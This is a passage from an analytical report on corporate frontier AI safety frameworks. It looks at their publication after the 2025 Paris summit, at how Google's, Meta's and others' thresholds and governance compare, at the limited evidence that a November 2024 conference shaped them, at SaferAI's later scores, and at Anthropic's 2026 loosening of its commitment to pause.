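| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | By March 2025 |

The publication date of Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is an estimate. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who work at Amazon, write that the company published it "as part of the Paris AI summit". Its file title ends in "final 2 9", which suggests that someone was still editing it on 9 February, the day before the summit opened. The frameworks from G42 and xAI were out by March, when METR (2025) reviewed the published policies, so either could have been slightly late.

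An early copy of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that soon after the summit, four of the original 16 signatories had still published no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR put IBM and Samsung in a separate category. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. The other ten had published a framework of the promised kind, if xAI's draft counts. Naver is one of the ten but is not in the table, because METR lists its framework before Meta's, apparently in order of publication.

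The count has hardly changed since. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* had 12 frameworks from the 20 companies that had by then signed, and the only addition was Nvidia's. None of the six original signatories that lacked a full framework after the summit had produced one. (The address of METR's list ends in "faisc", GovAI's abbreviation for the conference, but the page lists company policies, not conference papers.)

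Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced nine days after the summit opened that most signatories had not fully met it, and named Mistral, Meta and xAI as examples. This is a strict test, since it groups Meta, which missed at least one part, with Mistral, which had published nothing.

### What the new frameworks changed

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), published in the month of the conference, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It finds eight shared elements that companies could already copy, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Google's revision and Meta's new framework can be compared with these on three questions from the conference agenda: how to define a threshold, who inside the company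 decides, and what outsiders may check.

The older thresholds for biological weapons depended heavily on the word "significantly". Anthropic's threshold covered a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such a weapon, and Google DeepMind's covered one capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) kept the word, setting its threshold at a model that can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

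Google was more precise in other areas. To reach one of its cyber thresholds, a model must cut the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more" compared with the AI tools of 2024. A threshold for AI research gives double the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example.

Meta (2025) instead starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent and works back to what a model would have to do to cause them. One such catastrophe is an automated break-in to a large company's well-protected network. If a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario" and Meta can't mitigate the risk, the model reaches the "critical" threshold and Meta stops developing it. A model is "high" risk if it gives an attacker "significant uplift" without enabling a whole scenario. Meta would not release such a model until it had reduced the risk, but could keep developing it.

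The word "uniquely" makes the critical threshold hard to reach. If a rival had already released a model that could carry out the break-in, the framework, read literally, would not treat an equally capable Meta model as critical, because attackers would have another way to do it. Meta also limits its list to outcomes that nobody can achieve with existing tools. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a widely available ability protects few people. But a second model may be cheaper or easier to misuse than the first, particularly if Meta publishes its weights.

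Meta can also move its threshold after a model crosses it. Each of its threat scenarios covers only one essential part of the route to a catastrophe, so a model may help an attacker past that part and still leave other barriers in the way. If Meta finds such a barrier, it adds new scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again. This is reasonable, but Meta would be deciding where the threshold lies after seeing the test results, which Gekker and colleagues had advised against. Meta later replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", which should cover more models.

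Google and Meta were vaguer than Anthropic or OpenAI had been about who makes decisions. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allows its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" to approve temporary protections for a dangerous model, but they must share the plan with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the leadership made decisions with advice from a safety group, and the board could overrule the leadership. Under Google's revised framework, the plan for a model near a threshold goes to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The framework lists three councils as examples but does not specify which makes the final decision. Meta leaves the decision on release to "a leadership team".

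Outsiders gained little new ability to check the companies' work. Anthropic had already promised that a third party would review about once a year whether it followed its own procedures, and OpenAI had promised independent audits of its test results. In its revision, Google says it will "aim to" inform government authorities if one of its models poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", but Google itself decides whether a model does. Meta argues that releasing its models openly lets anyone assess them. This is an advantage over closed models, but most outsiders could start their assessments only after release, when Meta can no longer recall the weights. G42, a newcomer to such policies, promised more than Google or Meta: internal audits, annual external reviews and a transparency report.

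Google also loosened some promises in its revision. In the 2024 version, it aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning, but it now promises to test "regularly". Google DeepMind also wrote in 2024 that it "would" halt work or add other safeguards if its protections were not ready in time, whereas under the revision its response "may involve" a halt. However, Google now requires a safety case before the general release of any model that has reached one of its misuse thresholds, which it previously required only at higher levels of protection.

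### The evidence for and against influence

The acknowledgements in Google's revision are the best evidence of a link to the conference. Google thanks Apollo Research, the Carnegie Endowment, the Center for Long-Term Resilience, GovAI, METR, Redwood Research and AISI, all of which appear on the government's October list of invited organisations. A footnote on safety cases also cites AISI's template for inability arguments and GovAI's *Safety cases for frontier AI*, so the people revising the framework knew of research by both hosts.

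All of this could have happened without the conference, which the document never mentions. The field is so small that almost any set of advisers would have overlapped with the October list. Allan Dafoe, one of the leaders of the revision, had been on GovAI's board until 2024 and had little need of a conference to learn its views. Google DeepMind had also included safety cases in its framework six months before the conference.

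The feedback that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gave some companies doesn't show that the conference shaped what they published either, because GovAI lists it separately from the conference and doesn't name the companies. GovAI's director also wrote that companies had drawn on its researchers' work and expertise for their frameworks in 2024. This suggests that GovAI had influence, but doesn't show that the conference did.

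The conference could still have shaped what companies published through the company staff who attended. For example, a researcher might have persuaded someone from Microsoft or Cohere that a paragraph was too vague, and that person might have rewritten it afterwards. No public record connects any particular change to the conference. However, companies have little reason to credit a closed meeting, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that the conference had no influence.

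The Seoul deadline explains the timing far better than the conference does. Most companies that had promised a framework by the deadline published it that week or just before. Meta's framework opens by citing the commitments the company signed in May 2024, and Amazon's staff link theirs to the summit. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had announced its revised framework ahead of the Paris meeting.

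The content of the published frameworks had at least three other sources. One was *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published on 8 November 2024, 13 days before the conference. It recommends five components: risk identification, thresholds, assessments, mitigation and governance. It describes capability thresholds as current best practice and makes weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks the main focus of a framework. Google's revision cites it.

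Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) follows much the same order, moving from capabilities and risks through assessment and mitigations to governance. The Forum took its outline partly from the Seoul commitments, which Microsoft had also signed, so the similarity may not be due to the Forum's influence. The Forum's brief also cites GovAI's paper on risk thresholds, which means some of GovAI's ideas were reaching companies through their industry body before the conference began.

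METR has the best-documented influence of any outside organisation. Google and Amazon thank it, and G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* credits it as a collaborator alongside SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. METR has also written example frameworks and offers to help companies with their own. It was on the conference's guest list, so some of its advice may have been shared there, but the companies credit METR, not the event.

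Companies could also have copied from earlier frameworks. The three published before the Seoul summit already covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the later ones from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon cover both too, so this similarity is no evidence that the conference influenced them. Better evidence would be something missing from the older frameworks that participants had been asked to discuss.

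Meta's approach to thresholds is the closest match, since AISI had asked whether thresholds should depend only on a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published four days after Meta's framework, describes outcome-based thresholds in nearly the same words, including whether a model could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Meta and the Forum evidently shared the idea. They may have discussed it at the conference, but there is no record of it, and they had other opportunities.

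The new frameworks have documented links to the Seoul commitments, METR, the Forum, GovAI and AISI, but their link to the conference itself rests on timing and an overlap of people. Most of them would probably have appeared in February 2025 with much the same structure even without the November conference. Eleven weeks was long enough to improve a threshold or add a safeguard, but short for a large company to write a framework from scratch and get its lawyers to approve it.

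### How the frameworks scored a year later

In December 2025, the SaferAI paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded all 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gave a percentage score, supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. This is far more detailed than the seven letter grades in GovAI's rubric.

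Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent, which the researchers called the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
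| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies could improve most by copying one another. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Neither measure requires a scientific breakthrough, and other industries have used both for decades.

Thresholds are harder to set. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the researchers found that many thresholds still relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no way to measure them. AISI had raised this problem at the conference a year earlier, and the published frameworks still had not solved it.

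The scores give a company credit for promising a measure, even if it breaks the promise or the measure doesn't work. The benchmark came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and a different benchmark could produce different totals. SaferAI also graded G42's framework, which it had helped to develop. The comparisons between companies and between criteria are probably more reliable than the absolute figures. Nobody graded the unpublished drafts of November 2024 in the same way, so the scores cannot show whether the conference improved the frameworks.

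Vague wording matters more now that lawmakers have begun to rely on the frameworks. A California law, SB-53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. If a company promises only that it "may consider" a pause, a regulator will struggle to prove that the company violated its framework.

### What became of a promise to pause

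Companies have kept rewriting their frameworks, sometimes strengthening them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation that the first version lacked. Google DeepMind published its latest version in April 2026. According to an independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update was an improvement overall but still relied on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

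Anthropic's October 2024 policy, as METR quoted it the following month, covered models that needed stronger protection against theft than the company could yet provide. Anthropic could use temporary measures if they gave the same level of assurance. If these failed, it would delete the model's weights. It would also not train comparable or more capable models: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels.

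The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened this promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and a careless rival carries on, the dangerous model still gets built, and the careful company has less influence over what happens next. Google had used similar reasoning a year earlier, when it wrote in its revised framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

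If every company promises to pause only when it has a significant lead, then when two companies are level, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models are. The new exception therefore applies in a close race, when a company is most tempted to continue and a promise to pause is most useful. Commitment IV of the Seoul agreement, the promise to stop when mitigations fall short, makes no exception for competition, although signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why.
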